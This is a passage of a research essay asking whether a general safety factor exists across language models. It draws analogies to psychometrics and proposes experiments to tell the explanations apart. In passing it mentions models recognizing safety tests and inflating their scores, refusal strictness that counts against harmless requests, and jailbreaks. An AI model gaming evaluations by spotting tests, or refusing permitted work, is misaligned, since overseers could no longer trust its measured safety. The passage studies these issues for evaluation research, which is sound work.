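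A shared factor could also arise without a common cause. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas et al., 2006) describes mental abilities that start out unrelated but become positively correlated because they help one another grow. Something similar could happen in language models. A model that learns to recognize the limits of its knowledge might become better calibrated and make fewer false claims, and better judgement about what is true might help it recognize a misleading jailbreak. Improving one property would then improve related ones, though perhaps not all the others.

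Research on personality suggests that a general factor can partly reflect how test items are worded. Musek (2007), in *A General Factor of Personality*, found that people who describe themselves as agreeable also tend to describe themselves as conscientious, stable, outgoing and open, and proposed one broad trait behind all five. Bäckström, Björklund and Larsson (2009) suspected that some people just describe themselves more flatteringly than others. When they rewrote the questionnaire items in more neutral language, the general factor became much weaker. A comparable experiment on AI models would rewrite safety tests so that the approved answer was less obvious.

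The dispute over a general factor in mental illness is more about causes than scoring. Caspi and colleagues (2014) found in *The p Factor* that one general factor could account for much of the overlap between psychiatric disorders, and that people who scored high on it had more difficult lives. Critics accept the overlap but point out that disorders can also cause one another, as when anxiety disturbs sleep and poor sleep leads to depression. A general factor can be useful for prediction whichever side is right. Similarly, a safety factor for language models might help predict which models will fail an untried test but not identify anything a developer could adjust.

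### Tests that would separate the explanations

The table sets out what each explanation implies for a factor found after adjusting for capability.

| Check | Common disposition | Refusal strictness | Developer effort | Scoring or test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add tests of answering harmless requests | They load positively or not at all | They load negatively | Depends on developers' priorities | Depends on the scoring |
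| Compare models built with the same recipe | Factor may shrink | Factor may shrink | Factor disappears | Factor remains if models differ in style or test recognition |
| Change judges, formats and signs of a test | Factor remains | Factor remains if refusals still count | Factor remains | Factor shrinks |
| Train one property and measure the others | Others improve | Only tests that reward refusals change | Others do not change | Improvement depends on the scoring or test cues |

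An analyst could do the first check with existing benchmarks. The comparison within recipes is of limited use because three of the explanations allow the factor to shrink. The training experiment is the most informative, and it needs fewer models than a study of correlations because it compares two copies of the same model. Suppose researchers train one copy of each of 12 models to be more truthful and a second copy on neutral data, and harmlessness rises by an average of 0.3 standard deviations more in the first copies. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 across models, the standard error of its mean is 0.4/√12 = 0.12, and the result is statistically significant. Reliably detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 would take about 86 independent models.

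Even if that experiment established a lever, it would not establish a factor, because released models might hardly differ on that lever. Researchers would also have to measure each model's position on it before any further training and check whether that position predicts the model's residuals on several safety tests. Fine-tuned copies of one model are easy to compare this way because they share the same internal features, but models from different developers don't, so a direction found in one has no exact counterpart in another. Researchers could instead derive the direction separately in each model from the same contrast, such as Nadaf's reckless and cautious speakers, and express each model's position relative to those two extremes.
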